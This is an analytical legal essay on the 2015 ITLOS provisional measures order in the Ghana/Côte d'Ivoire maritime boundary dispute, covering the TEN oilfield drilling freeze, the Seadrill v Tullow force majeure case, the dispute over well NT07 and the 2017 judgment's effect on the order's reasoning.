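The $2.2 billion needs a larger discount. Oil that Ghana did not sell in 2017 would still be in the reservoir, so most of that income would have been delayed and only some of it might have been lost. Delay would still have been expensive, because Ghana had earmarked oil income to repay several international bonds. Ghana also noted that the expected $2.2 billion was more than its 2015 education budget. But the projection looks too high. TEN's production vessel could process 80,000 barrels of oil a day. At the March 2015 price of roughly $55 a barrel, a full year at that rate would have been worth about $1.6 billion before costs and the companies' share. The ministry must have expected a much higher price or counted wider benefits to the economy.

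Ghana also described the threat to its oil industry very broadly. According to the record published by ITLOS, its attorney general, Marietta Brew Appiah-Oppong, told the hearing that the measures would shut down "a major part of Ghana's established petroleum industry". She said the state had received nearly $1 billion from oil in 2014. That money came from Jubilee, which lay outside the disputed area and would have kept producing. The measures threatened future income and a company that had already spent heavily to obtain it.

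Even after these deductions, a full suspension would probably have cost Ghana and its licensees about a billion dollars and caused a two-year delay. The written statement contains no estimate for a ban on new wells alone, which is what the judges ordered.

### Nobody had promised to pay Ghana back

The Special Chamber had just decided that Côte d'Ivoire's loss of oil revenue would not be irreparable, because Ghana could repay it. Ghana's billion-dollar loss was also financial, so it is fair to ask why the Chamber gave it so much weight.

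Near the end of its written statement, Ghana pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire had not offered to compensate it if the measures turned out to be unjustified. In many national courts, a party seeking an interim injunction must promise to cover the other side's losses if the case later fails. English lawyers call this a cross-undertaking in damages. Ghana quoted Lawrence Collins, an English judge and scholar, who saw "an obvious justice" in making a state that asks for interim measures liable in the same way, perhaps with security provided in advance. Collins thought compensation for an unjustified injunction was common enough in private litigation to be a general principle of law.

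The two countries' financial risks were therefore different. If Côte d'Ivoire won, it could ask the Special Chamber to order Ghana to hand over the proceeds of the oil. But if Ghana won after a two-year suspension, it would have no obvious claim against a neighbour that had merely asked a court for protection, so it might never have been compensated for its losses, even though money could in principle have repaired them. The judges did not give this reason in paragraphs 99 to 101, but it makes their decision easier to defend.

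The same point counts against the drilling ban the judges did impose. They did not ask Côte d'Ivoire for any undertaking in return, so Ghana and its licensees had to bear the cost whoever won. They also did not require Ghana to put income from TEN into a separate account, which would have given Côte d'Ivoire some security without stopping the work.

Requiring an undertaking raises a good practical objection, mainly in the case of a full suspension. Côte d'Ivoire could hardly have guaranteed a billion dollars or more, and a poorer state should not lose its chance of protection because it cannot post security. A promise to cover the cost of postponing some wells would have been much smaller, and it would have given Côte d'Ivoire a reason to ask only for what it needed.

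### Two arguments about the sea

Both countries also cited the marine environment in support of their cases. Côte d'Ivoire said that Ghana's operations were polluting it, and Ghana replied that stopping them would be dangerous. The judges accepted Ghana's argument and rejected Côte d'Ivoire's, although little evidence was published for either.

Côte d'Ivoire said satellite images showed traces of drilling mud and discharges from ships and platforms. It warned of damage to coastal wetlands near the border, including a national park, and blamed Ghana's oil industry for dead whales on the beaches. Ghana denied all of this. It said satellite images were a poor way to identify oil pollution, and that much of what they showed seemed to be flowing out of a river in Côte d'Ivoire. It added that whales had also washed up in places with no oil industry, that Côte d'Ivoire's own fields were closer to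 the park than any of Ghana's in the disputed area, and that Côte d'Ivoire had never complained to it about pollution before going to court. In paragraph 67 of the order, the judges rejected the allegations for lack of evidence.

In paragraph 99, the judges accepted Ghana's argument that a halt could seriously endanger the marine environment, in particular because equipment would deteriorate. Mensah recorded a more specific version, that some of the wells already drilled might flood. Evidence for either claim is hard to find. In a long section of its written statement on the marine environment, Ghana defended its record with details of inspections, spill plans and an emergency exercise that Tullow held in late 2014, but did not argue that a halt would cause pollution. Elsewhere, it mentioned the decay of unfinished infrastructure as a financial loss. Appiah-Oppong's opening speech at the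 hearing was about lost partners, finance, jobs and development. If Ghana had engineering evidence that stopping was dangerous, it left that evidence out of its main written argument, and the judges cited none in paragraph 99.

An abandoned well can leak if nobody maintains it, but a court could have allowed maintenance while stopping everything else. Tullow's own plans also suggest that a drilled well can be left for some time before it is completed. When the Order came, the *West Leo* was due to be completing ten wells at TEN until the autumn of 2016, so Tullow expected to leave some of them unfinished for more than a year. And if Tullow's timeline is right, the pipes and control cables had not yet arrived, so there was little equipment on the seabed to deteriorate, and the argument was weaker than it would have been a year later.

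The judges thus required sufficient evidence from Côte d'Ivoire but accepted from Ghana a danger that "could" arise. This is partly justified, because Côte d'Ivoire was asking for an exceptional order and had to make the case for it, while Ghana only had to give the judges a reason to hesitate. Still, the difference matters to anyone who sees the Order as an example of precaution, in the usual sense of acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. A court that took this approach to protecting the sea would have given more weight to Côte d'Ivoire's allegations, or at least treated both sides' fears alike.

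In the Order, the phrase "prudence and caution" supports only the duties to monitor and cooperate. Ghana had quoted the same phrase from a 2003 case between Malaysia and Singapore over land reclamation, in which ITLOS used it to require the two states to exchange information and assess the risks together.

The drilling ban was based instead on a state's claim to control its own seabed. According to the press release from ITLOS (2015), the Special Chamber considered the ban appropriate "in order to preserve the rights of Côte d'Ivoire". Preventing pollution was probably not the judges' main aim, because they let a new oilfield start production, with a ship full of crude oil moored above it, while banning exploration wells whatever their safety record.

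### The advantage of building first

If a half-built project is too expensive to stop, a country that expects a lawsuit has a reason to build quickly. Côte d'Ivoire had accused Ghana of doing this, and the Order did little to discourage it, because whether work could continue depended on how far it had got by 25 April 2015. Tullow lost the EN10 well in the Enyenra field, which it had planned to drill in June, but could probably have kept it if the drillship had arrived in early April.

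Ghana replied that it had not been racing anyone. It had signed the contracts for its nine blocks between 2002 and 2009, when Côte d'Ivoire's own maps and licences still followed the old line. Ghana's parliament had approved the 2006 agreement for the block containing TEN in public session. Côte d'Ivoire raised no objection with Tullow until September 2011. Even after Ghana went to arbitration, Côte d'Ivoire threatened on 31 October 2014 to ask for provisional measures unless Ghana met its demands within two weeks, but then waited until the end of February 2015 to do so.

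This was an argument from estoppel, the rule that a state cannot go back on an impression it has created if another state has relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by the reversal. Ghana also argued from incentives that if Côte d'Ivoire succeeded, any coastal state could announce a new boundary and then ask a court to stop its neighbour's work on the other side of the old one. A rule that favours objectors therefore encourages late and opportunistic claims, though the opposite rule encourages builders to rush.

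Ghana's account of its reliance is persuasive for the early years and much less so for the later ones. By its own figures, Tullow and its partners had invested $630 million in TEN when they received a formal objection, and over $3 billion by March 2015. Roughly four fifths of the money was therefore spent after the objection. Ghana approved the development plan that led to most of that spending twenty months after the companies received the objection. The companies could still say that they had contracts to honour and an oilfield they had found in good faith. Côte d'Ivoire had also made its position less clear than it should have, since some of its publications in 2012 still described wells near the old line as next to the Ghanaian border. But a company that spends $2 billion in these circumstances is knowingly taking a risk.

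The judges rejected the estoppel argument in 2017. Mensah (2017), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah*, agreed with them, but thought Ghana had a plausible reason to believe that Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the line. This view also seems to fit the 2015 decision, since Ghana had enough grounds for its belief to make a sudden halt seem harsh, though not enough to prevent Côte d'Ivoire from disputing the boundary.

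The judges could have removed the reward for building during the dispute by choosing an earlier date, such as September 2011, and stopping work on anything begun after it. But that would have stopped most of the development at TEN and caused the losses they wanted to avoid. They let Ghana continue at its own risk instead. Mensah noted in 2015 that Ghana might have to pay reparations if part of the area proved to be Ivorian. This made building first less attractive, because whoever built the field could lose it along with its income. That risk deters building only if a court is willing to order payment, and in 2015 nobody could be sure that this one would.

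### Twenty-nine months without new wells

The freeze lasted from 25 April 2015 until the Judgment on 23 September 2017. It disrupted TEN less than one might expect. On the day of the Order, David Lawrie, the Tullow executive in charge of West African production, wrote in an email that it was "business as usual". Ghana sent Tullow a copy of the Order on 4 May and confirmed in writing on 11 June that the company could complete the wells it had drilled and finish drilling those it had started, including NT07.

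The London lawsuit made Tullow's internal plans public, so its plans before and after the Order can be compared. Before the Order, Tullow meant to use the *West Leo* mostly to complete ten wells at TEN until October 2016, then move it to the fields around Jubilee until the contract ended in mid-2018. The new schedule Tullow had after the Order, dated 24 June 2015, was nearly identical. Teare called the EN10 well "the one casualty". The drillship *Stena Drillmax* was to have drilled it and the *West Leo* to have completed it.

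Lawrie told the court that the Order had also materially affected the wider plan to drill as many as 24 wells at TEN. This is true in that about a dozen remained and Tullow could not drill any new ones. But the schedules suggest that it would not have drilled many of them before the Judgment anyway. Tullow's partners had already refused to pay for two rigs, and the one they kept was due to leave TEN in October 2016. The price of oil had collapsed in 2014, and companies in general were cutting back on drilling. In March 2016 Tullow decided to postpone its new wells around Jubilee to save money, although the Order did not apply there.

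The freeze made it harder to respond to low output at TEN. First oil came on schedule, but in 2017 the fields averaged about 56,000 barrels a day, or 70 percent of the vessel's processing capacity. Tullow attributed the low output partly to the ban on new wells and partly to difficulty managing pressure in the Enyenra reservoir. New wells are a common remedy for such problems, since they can inject water or draw oil from another part of the reservoir. The gap between output and capacity, 24,000 barrels a day, was worth a little under $500 million over the year at 2017 prices. This is an upper limit on what the freeze cost TEN that year, because new wells might not have closed the gap, they would have cost money to drill, and the oil they would have produced could still be sold later.

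Companies with other blocks in the disputed area may have suffered more in proportion. They had no half-finished project to continue, and the Order stopped them from drilling at all. How much money they lost depends on what they would have found, since postponing a dry well would have saved them money.

### Who paid for the *West Leo*

The largest cost that anyone tried to blame on the Order was for an idle rig, the *West Leo*. Tullow had hired it from Seadrill, a drilling contractor, for about $600,000 a day under a contract that ran until June 2018. By the end of 2016, similar rigs cost $150,000 to $200,000 a day. Tullow had planned to move the rig to the fields around Jubilee after it finished at TEN, but it needed the government to approve a new development plan there. The government rejected the plan in December 2015, partly over gas prices. In February 2016, engineers found a damaged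 bearing in the turret that holds Jubilee's production vessel in place. Repairs would cost an estimated $335 million, and the government put the plan on hold until it knew what would happen to the vessel.

The *West Leo* finished its last job at TEN on 1 October 2016, and Tullow gave it no more work. Seadrill laid the rig up in Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands. In December Tullow ended the contract and refused to pay for the remaining time, relying on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of certain events outside its control. The clause listed a "drilling moratorium imposed by the government" as one of these events. Tullow said that the Order was such a moratorium and had left the rig without work. Seadrill sued for $277.4 million.

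Teare first had to decide whether Ghana's government had imposed a moratorium, because the Special Chamber had addressed its order to Ghana, and Ghana's letter of 4 May 2015 had only invited Tullow to comply. He held that the letter amounted to a moratorium between the government and the company, since everyone understood that Ghana expected Tullow to obey. Tullow argued that the moratorium took effect only in October 2016, when the permitted work at TEN ran out. Teare disagreed because the ban had already prevented Tullow from drilling EN10 in the summer of 2015.

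Teare then found that the rig's idleness had two effective causes. Tullow could not drill new wells at TEN because of the moratorium, and it could not drill around Jubilee because the government had not approved its plan. Only the moratorium was on the contract's list of excuses. English law has no single rule for such cases. If two events cause a loss and an insurance policy excludes one of them, the insurer does not have to pay. But a shipping company does have to pay for cargo damaged by both an unseaworthy ship and a danger for which the company was not responsible. So Teare looked at the wording of this contract. The clause applied "if and to the extent that" a listed event had prevented Tullow from performing, and he read this as requiring the event to be the sole effective cause. The moratorium had not stopped Tullow from drilling around Jubilee, where it had intended to send the rig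 all along, so Tullow could not rely on the moratorium as an excuse.

Tullow's internal emails did not help its case. Some staff referred to "Project Voldemort", which one witness accepted was about ending the *West Leo* contract through force majeure. Another executive had asked whether the Order could be used for this purpose "with a bit of manipulation". Teare was not surprised that a company paying three or four times the market rate would look for a way out, and he did not decide the case on Tullow's motives. But he found, despite what its witnesses said in court, that by 2016 Tullow saw good economic sense in delaying the Jubilee plan.

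Tullow would have lost even if the moratorium had been the only cause, because the contract required it to make reasonable efforts to get round any such event. According to the official summary of the ruling, *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2018), the judge found four other places where Tullow could have used the rig. They were less profitable, but that did not entitle Tullow to ignore Seadrill's interests.

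Reports of the amount differ. CMS Law-Now's *Oil gas drilling down into termination for force majeure* (2018), a law firm's briefing, put it at approximately $254 million, and Essex Court Chambers' *The Limits of Force Majeure* (2018) put it at more than $250 million. The Global Legal Post's *Plaintiff wins USD 273 million Ghana force majeure case* reported a higher sum, plus interest. Tullow Oil's *High Court Judgment* (2018), the company's announcement to investors, said the payment covered a termination fee and standby fees for the 60 days before the contract ended. The contract set these at 60 percent and 95 percent of the daily rate, respectively. At a daily rate of about $600,000, they total roughly $240 million before tax, which is closer to $254 million than to the higher sum, though the parties also argued about Ghanaian taxes.

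Most of what Tullow paid had little to do with the Order. It had agreed to an expensive rig before the price of oil fell, and it had no approved plan for using the rig around Jubilee. If the turret had not failed and the government had approved the plan, the rig could have gone there in October 2016, as Tullow had originally intended. The *West Leo* would then have lost only the completion of one well to the drilling ban.

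## What counted as new drilling

The judges banned "new drilling" without defining the term. Less than three months later, a crew working for Tullow resumed drilling NT07, a well in the disputed area that Tullow had started before the Order and left unfinished. Côte d'Ivoire argued that this breached the ban, but Ghana considered it a continuation of existing work, and in 2017 the Special Chamber agreed with Ghana.

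### An act or a hole

"Drilling" can mean the act of boring into rock or the resulting hole. If the judges meant the act, they banned any fresh cutting, even in an old well, but if they meant the hole, they banned only new wells. They first used the phrase "new drilling" in paragraph 102 of the Order, as a contrast to the ongoing activities in paragraph 99, "in respect of which drilling has already taken place". An unfinished well fits both descriptions, because a crew has drilled part of it and still has to drill the rest. Mensah's paraphrase of the ban, "new exploration or exploitation drilling", is equally ambiguous, as quoted in The Business Analyst's *As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015).

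Ghana took the ban to cover only new wells. At the hearing on 7 February 2017, Daniel Alexander, counsel for Ghana, urged the judges to read their Order as a whole (ITLOS, 2017). They had noted Ghana's warning that a halt at TEN would be "financially ruinous", and he argued that they could not have meant "new" to forbid work they had permitted a few paragraphs earlier.

In its rejoinder, the second round of its written argument, Côte d'Ivoire (2016) applied the ban to "any action consisting of crushing the rock" that was not already in progress on 25 April 2015. It pointed out that the judges could have written "no new wells" but had chosen broader words. It also relied on their finding that damage to the seabed was irreparable. On this reading, the judges let Ghana use its existing holes because that damage was already done, and protected the rock that was still intact. Unlike Ghana's reading,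 this explains both the ban and the exception with a single principle.

The principle covers too much. Completing a well includes perforating the reservoir rock, and production takes oil out of it, so both alter the shelf. A ban on all further physical change would have stopped TEN, which the judges had expressly declined to do. Côte d'Ivoire therefore tied its definition of drilling to a rotating drill bit. But the judges did not explain in their reasons why a drill bit should matter more than the explosives used to perforate the same well.

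Côte d'Ivoire also quoted dictionaries and industry glossaries, which supported both sides. In a glossary from the French oil company Total, *forage*, the French word for drilling, can also mean the resulting hole or a finished well. A glossary from Colorado's oil regulator includes deepening a well in its definition of drilling, as Côte d'Ivoire wanted, but it also includes completion, which Côte d'Ivoire treated as a separate activity.

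### Well NT07

NT07 is a water-injection well that maintains pressure for a producing well, NT01. Tullow started drilling it on 15 March 2015, about two weeks after Côte d'Ivoire asked for provisional measures and two weeks before the hearing. By the date of the Order, the crew had reached 2,740 metres, sealed the well and left. On 11 June, Ghana authorised Tullow to finish it. Drilling resumed on 13 July and ended on 5 August at 4,136 metres.

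The second campaign therefore added 1,396 metres, about a third of the final depth. Its share of the rock drilled may have been larger, because drillers usually measure depth from the rig and the sea above TEN is one to two kilometres deep. If Tullow's figures include the water, its crew drilled roughly half of the rock, or more, after the Order.

Côte d'Ivoire accused Ghana of hurrying the first campaign while the judges were considering a freeze, and of hiding it from them. The evidence of hurry is weak. Alexander showed the judges a list of 18 wells drilled at TEN since 2009, including three in 2013, three in 2014 and only one, NT07, in 2015, and said that Ghana had approved all of them well before the lawsuit. The accusation of hiding the well is harder to answer. Tullow's witness statement of 18 March 2015 described ten wells but did not mention that the company had started another three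 days earlier. On 30 March Ghana's representative told the judges that companies had drilled the wells in the contested waters "many years ago". According to Côte d'Ivoire, the drillship *Stena DrillMax* was working on NT07 as she spoke.

The two countries also disagreed about what would have happened if Tullow had left the well at 2,740 metres. This mattered because the judges had exempted ongoing work to avoid heavy losses and danger to the sea. Alexander compared a half-drilled well to a half-built building. He said the hole could become unstable or corrode and might be unusable later, and that finishing it was good oilfield practice.

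Adama Kamara, an Ivorian lawyer, answered him at a hearing three days later, as recorded in ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* (2017). Citing Tullow's own reports, he said that the crew had cased the well to its full depth, plugged the bottom with cement and capped the top. McDade, Tullow's chief operating officer, had said only that leaving the well would require "additional monitoring to verify environmental integrity". NT07 was also not one of the ten wells that TEN needed for first oil.

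Kamara's argument was stronger. Ghana gave no figure for the loss, and a large one is hard to construct. At Tullow's rate of $1.25 million a day for a rig and services, the first campaign cost at most about $50 million, and most of that would not have been wasted if the crew had come back after the Judgment. NT01 might have produced less oil in the meantime, but it started only in September 2016, a year before the Judgment. The cost of stopping NT07 was small compared with the roughly $1 billion that had justified letting TEN continue.

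Rigs also worked on wells other than NT07 after the Order. Côte d'Ivoire counted 15 campaigns at TEN between 25 April 2015 and 30 September 2016, totalling 496 days. Each campaign was an uninterrupted period of work by one rig on one well. The reports for 107 of those days, covering eight of 11 wells, were drilling reports, and the rest were completion reports. Only one job was already in progress on the day of the Order, the completion of a gas-injection well by the *West Leo*.

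These numbers are less damaging than they look. Most of the days were spent on completion rather than drilling. NT07 accounts for 24 of the 107 drilling days and is the only well for which Côte d'Ivoire gave a depth of newly cut rock. Some of the other 83 days may have been spent on jobs such as drilling out the cement plugs in suspended wells, which needs a drill bit but cuts little or no new rock. However, McDade had written that a rig typically returned to a TEN well "to deepen the well and/or run a 'completion'", so Tullow may have deepened other wells too.

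### Why Ghana won

In *Some comments on Ghana's alleged violation of provisional measure (a)*, a March 2017 post on a law-of-the-sea blog at the University of Tromsø, Natalia Ermolina expected Ghana to win and predicted that the judges would allow further drilling in an existing borehole. She saw no evidence that Ghana had opened a new well since the Order. She thought paragraph 99 protected drilling already under way, allowing for "the necessary breaks", so a well kept its protection after the rig left. She also noted that paragraph 100, where the judges rejected a full suspension, does not contain the word "ongoing".

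Ermolina's point about breaks is good. According to McDade, Tullow typically drilled its TEN wells in one or two continuous operations, so a pause did not mean it had abandoned the job. Her point about paragraph 100 is weaker. A full suspension may have been an undue burden, but stopping any one part of the work might not have been. Bankes had already read the Order the same way in 2015, though without discussing the point at length.

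The Special Chamber addressed whether Ghana had violated the Order in paragraphs 650 to 652 of its Judgment, *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (ITLOS, 2017). It acknowledged that drilling had taken place under Ghana's control since the Order, but found that this drilling was "on wells already drilled" and therefore part of the ongoing activities that paragraphs 99 and 100 of the Order had allowed to continue. The judges concluded unanimously that Ghana had not violated the provisional measures.

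The judges did not explain why a well with more than a kilometre left to drill was "already drilled". They summarised both sides' arguments about NT07 but did not mention the well in their own analysis. They quoted paragraphs 99 and 100 in full but left out paragraphs 88 to 91, where they had explained why altering the seabed was irreparable. They also did not ask whether stopping NT07 would have caused the losses or dangers that paragraph 99 was meant to prevent.

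As a result, Ghana's compliance depended on whether a crew had already worked at the well before 25 April, as one had at NT07. If Tullow had drilled a new well 1,396 metres deep in July 2015 instead of deepening NT07 by that distance, it would have crushed about as much rock, just as permanently, but Ghana would have been in breach. If the ban was meant to protect the rock, the earlier work at NT07 should not matter.

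The better defence of treating new wells differently from unfinished ones is that companies need a line they can apply. The date a drill bit first enters the seabed, which the industry calls the spud date, is easy to establish. A weaker defence is that the harm lay in taking a decision away from Côte d'Ivoire, and that finishing a well arguably took nothing further because Ghana had already decided to put it there. But whether to continue is also a decision, and it was the one Côte d'Ivoire had asked for.

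Kamara mainly objected that such a line would be too easy to exploit. If starting a well is enough, he said, then drilling "if only by one metre" before the ban entitles a company to do anything in the same hole afterwards. A company that expected a freeze could start a shallow hole at every site it planned to drill and come back later. The Judgment sets no minimum depth and does not address his objection. But NT07 was very different from his example, and the judges could probably have treated a series of token holes as bad faith, or as the kind of unilateral action that measure (e) forbade.

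The ruling also came too late to guide anyone. In 2015, Tullow was unsure whether it could finish NT07 and asked the Ghanaian government, which had an interest in saying yes. When the judges interpreted the ban, they had just found that Ghana had drilled only in its own waters. That drilling could still have breached the ban, since the judges affirmed that provisional measures are binding in their own right, but they had less reason to be strict than in July 2015.

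### What Ghana could and could not do

The table below covers the main stages of an oil project. The second column is based on the text of the Order alone, and the third on the Order as the Special Chamber interpreted it in the Judgment.

| Activity | As worded in 2015 | As read in 2017 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic survey | allowed | allowed | It involves no drilling, though measure (b) limited the use of the data |
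| New exploration well | barred | barred | There is no earlier drilling for it to continue |
| Appraisal well | barred | barred | It is a new hole, even in a field that a company has already found |
| Deepening a started well | unclear | allowed | It means new cutting in an old hole, and the judges went by the hole |
| Completion of a drilled well | allowed | allowed | It is work on a well that already exists |
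| Installing seabed equipment | allowed | allowed | It involves no drilling, though it does change the seabed |
| First production from drilled wells | allowed | allowed | It uses existing wells, and the judges had declined to stop exploitation |
| Granting a new permit | unclear | unclear | No measure mentions permits, but measure (e) might apply |

The judges ruled directly only on drilling. The third-column entries for equipment and production follow from their finding that Ghana had complied, because Tullow had by then installed the equipment and begun producing oil.

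Ghana's government took the lack of any measure on permits as permission to issue them. In a statement reported by MyJoyOnline, it said it could continue offshore exploration and grant new concessions if it wished. A company with a new concession in the disputed area could have surveyed its block but not drilled there. Côte d'Ivoire might have objected that a new concession would violate measure (e), which prohibited aggravating the dispute, but the complaint it brought under that measure was about documents.

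Even on Ghana's reading, the ban had some effect. Ghana told the judges that no company had started a well anywhere in the disputed area since the Order, and Côte d'Ivoire did not identify one. After the Judgment, Graphic Online reported that Tullow had announced it would resume drilling at TEN by the end of 2017. Still, the ban was much narrower than paragraph 632 of the Judgment suggests. The judges wrote there that Ghana had "suspended its activities" by carrying out the Order, but rigs spent hundreds of days at TEN between the Order and the Judgment.

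### How the judges checked

The Special Chamber had no inspectors and relied on the two governments for information. Each had to file an initial report by 25 May 2015, after which, according to the ITLOS press release, the Chamber's president could ask for more. Measure (c) required Ghana to monitor all activity in the disputed area continuously. But Ghana had licensed the companies it was monitoring, and the stated purpose was to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, not to record who was drilling where.

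The main step Ghana reported was sending the companies a copy of the Order on 4 May, with a letter inviting them to comply and to keep adequate records of what they did. Kamara complained that Ghana had behaved "like a mere messenger" and left the companies to interpret a ban that the judges had addressed to Ghana. The complaint was somewhat unfair, since Ghana also answered Tullow's question about NT07, but Ghana's letter to the companies did not define new drilling either.

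After press reports and Tullow's public statements suggested that rigs were operating in the area, Côte d'Ivoire wrote to Ghana for information on 27 July 2015. The crew at NT07 was then in the third week of its second campaign. The two governments met in Accra on 10 September, where Ghana answered questions but declined to hand over documents, saying that it "did not believe this was required".

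Ghana first acknowledged in its written reply of July 2016 that NT07 had been only partly drilled at the time of the Order. The crew had finished the well almost a year earlier. Côte d'Ivoire had asked again for documents on 4 July, seeking daily reports. Ghana considered this excessive and refused on 25 August on the ground that the documents were not reasonably necessary.

On 29 August 2016, Côte d'Ivoire turned to the Special Chamber's president, Boualem Bouguetaia. He wrote to both governments on 23 September, instructing Ghana to produce documents on its activities since the Order. Ghana sent them on 14 October, in a set numbered up to 2,536. Côte d'Ivoire remarked that Ghana could evidently have obtained them easily all along.

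Even then, Ghana did not supply one item Bouguetaia had requested, the compliance file that he understood Ghana had told the oil companies to compile. Ghana replied that it could not specifically require companies to submit such files, although its letter of 4 May had told them to keep records of the steps they took. In the Judgment, the judges observed that Ghana had not provided everything immediately and had done so only after the president intervened, but they held that this "cannot reasonably be considered" a violation. A government under a similar order could conclude that it may refuse its opponent's requests until a judge intervenes.

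These arrangements could probably have exposed a new well. A rig has to stay over the same spot for weeks, and Côte d'Ivoire had already used satellite images to track rigs and ships. A rig where no company had drilled before would have been strong evidence of a breach. Deepening an existing well is much harder to detect from outside, because a rig looks the same from above whether it is drilling a well or completing one. To tell the two apart, Côte d'Ivoire needed the daily reports, which Tullow wrote and Ghana held.

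Côte d'Ivoire's reading of the ban would therefore have been hard to enforce without regular access to those reports. This is a practical argument for Ghana's reading, though the judges did not make it. They could also have made the stricter rule workable by ordering Ghana to hand over the drilling reports every month.

Alexander told the judges that Côte d'Ivoire could have returned to them if it truly believed Ghana was violating the Order, and that its failure to do so "speaks loudly". But by the time Côte d'Ivoire received the drilling reports, the second campaign at NT07 had been over for 14 months, so it was too late to stop it.

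## What the 2017 judgment did to the order's reasoning

The boundary that the Special Chamber drew on 23 September 2017 left Ghana with TEN and every other place in the disputed area where its licensees had worked. The judges added that Ghana would not have violated Côte d'Ivoire's sovereign rights even if some of the oil had turned out to be Ivorian. This does not fit easily with either position they took in 2015, when they banned new drilling because it might damage those rights beyond repair and assumed that Ghana could pay for any lost oil revenue later.

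### The boundary

Ghana's main argument was that the judges did not need to draw a boundary, because fifty years of oil licences, survey permits and maps already amounted to a tacit agreement on one. The judges unanimously rejected this. They required "compelling" evidence, and Bankes, in *ITLOS Judgment in the Maritime Boundary Dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* (2017), explains why Ghana's did not meet that standard. Côte d'Ivoire had objected more than once. The two governments had also spent years negotiating a boundary, which they would have had little reason to do if they had already agreed on one. And oil licences concern only the seabed, whereas the boundary also had to divide the waters above it. Ghana's estoppel argument relied on much the same facts and failed too.

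The judges were also concerned about what other states would learn from the case. Neighbouring states often line up their oil blocks just to avoid a dispute, and treating the edge of a block as a border would mean "penalizing a State for exercising such caution and prudence". A state that stays on its own side of a provisional line therefore does not give up its claim to the other side.

Ghana got almost the line it had claimed, but on different legal grounds. The judges rejected the angle bisector that Côte d'Ivoire wanted and used equidistance, as courts had in most recent cases. They saw no reason to adjust the result. The Ivorian coast curves inwards, but this cut into Côte d'Ivoire's waters only from 163 nautical miles out. The location of the oil would have mattered only if the line threatened "catastrophic repercussions" for people's livelihoods. *The Ghana-Côte D'Ivoire Maritime Boundary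 Dispute* (Tsikata, 2022), written by a member of Ghana's team, says Ghana received a net 80.5 square kilometres more than it had claimed, out of a disputed area of 30,000. Both governments accepted the decision the same day. According to Offshore's *Special chamber fixes maritime boundary between Ghana and Côte d'lvoire*, the new line still required changes to practically all the oil and gas blocks on either side.

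### A right that Ghana could not violate

Côte d'Ivoire also asked the judges to hold Ghana responsible for its drilling. The agreement that sent the case to the Special Chamber covered only the boundary, so Ghana could have objected that the judges had no power to decide this claim. Ghana argued the merits instead, and the judges took that as consent. *The Curious Case of Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2019), an article in the Asian Journal of International Law, describes this as a questionable basis for jurisdiction.

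Côte d'Ivoire argued that a state has rights over its continental shelf from the outset, without having to proclaim them, and that a judgment only reveals where the shelf ends. It concluded that any seabed the judges found to be Ivorian had always been Ivorian, so Ghana had been drilling there without permission. Ghana agreed that a judgment only declares existing rights, but denied that this made it liable for using an area that both countries had long treated as Ghanaian. It said that if drilling in disputed waters automatically violated the eventual owner's rights, courts would have repeatedly found such violations in boundary cases, but no court ever had.

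The judges disagreed with both countries about what a boundary judgment does. As ITLOS published it, their reasoning in paragraphs 589 to 594 has four steps:

1. Each state has a genuine entitlement to the shelf off its own coast, and the two entitlements can overlap.
2. Where they overlap, only a decision on the boundary gives one of them priority.
3. The decision therefore helps to create the division. Lawyers call such a decision constitutive, as opposed to declaratory.
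4. Activity before the decision does not violate the winner's rights, as long as both states claimed the area in good faith.

The condition in the last step is easy to meet because it concerns a government's claim to the waters, not its drilling there. The judges found that Ghana knew, or should have known, that TEN lay in waters Côte d'Ivoire claimed, but this made no difference. A government that honestly believes in its own claim can drill despite its neighbour's objections and still satisfy the rule.

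None of this was necessary to decide the case, since Ghana had worked only in what proved to be its own waters. Bankes could not see why the judges had ruled on the hypothetical case at all, or why they had done so in such broad terms. Their legal authority for that ruling was also weak. They quoted a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice refused to declare that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights in a disputed area. In the quoted passage, the Court said only that it had now settled the boundary and given Colombia part of the area. It did not mention good faith or any power of a judgment to create rights.

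The fullest criticism comes from van Logchem (2019), in *The Rights and Obligations of States in Disputed Maritime Areas*. In 1969 the International Court of Justice described a state's rights over its shelf as inherent and said that drawing a boundary does not share out the seabed afresh. Van Logchem asks how inherent or exclusive a right can be if a neighbour with an honest claim is free to drill in the same area. He also offers a milder reading, in which both states have rights before the judgment but those rights become exclusive only with it. This seems closer to what the judges wrote, because they began by saying that both states had an entitlement. Even on this reading, Côte d'Ivoire had a right that it could not have enforced against Ghana until the case was over.

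### What happened to the promise of compensation

In paragraph 88 of the Order, the judges treated lost oil revenue as a harm that Ghana could compensate for. But under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, which the judges restated in the Judgment, a state owes reparation for damage caused by a wrongful act. If drilling before the judgment was not wrongful, it is unclear why Ghana would have owed anything. The judges found no wrongful act, so they said they did not need to consider reparation.

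If the Judgment had awarded TEN to Côte d'Ivoire, the country would have gained the field but had no obvious claim to the oil that Ghana's licensees had already sold. Based on its average output for 2017, TEN produced about 15 million barrels between January and the date of the Judgment, worth roughly $800 million before costs.

Before the judgment, both sides had argued about what Ghana might have to pay. In 2015 Ghana had called damages a complete remedy, and Mensah had warned that Ghana might owe reparations. In its later pleadings Ghana denied any violation, but said that if Côte d'Ivoire won any of the area, its only financial loss would be the net revenue from the oil. Côte d'Ivoire also asked for the return of information and for compensation for lost production and for damage to "rocks and deposits", which it had said in 2015 that money could not repair. A party can reasonably accept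 money as second best, but Ghana thought it "absurd" to pay for changes to the seabed that Côte d'Ivoire had wanted to make itself.

Commentators have noticed part of this problem. Ermolina and Yiallourides (2017), in *State responsibility for unilateral hydrocarbon activities in disputed maritime areas*, point out that the drilling state has no duty to provide full reparation under the new rule, which they think seems to contradict the Order's finding of irreversible harm. Van Logchem calls the ruling "a clear break" with the Order, and *The Curious Case of Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* also finds the two decisions inconsistent. These criticisms mostly concern the damage the judges had called irreversible. The damage they had called repairable raises at least as serious a problem, because Côte d'Ivoire had to tolerate production at TEN on the understanding that it could recover the money.

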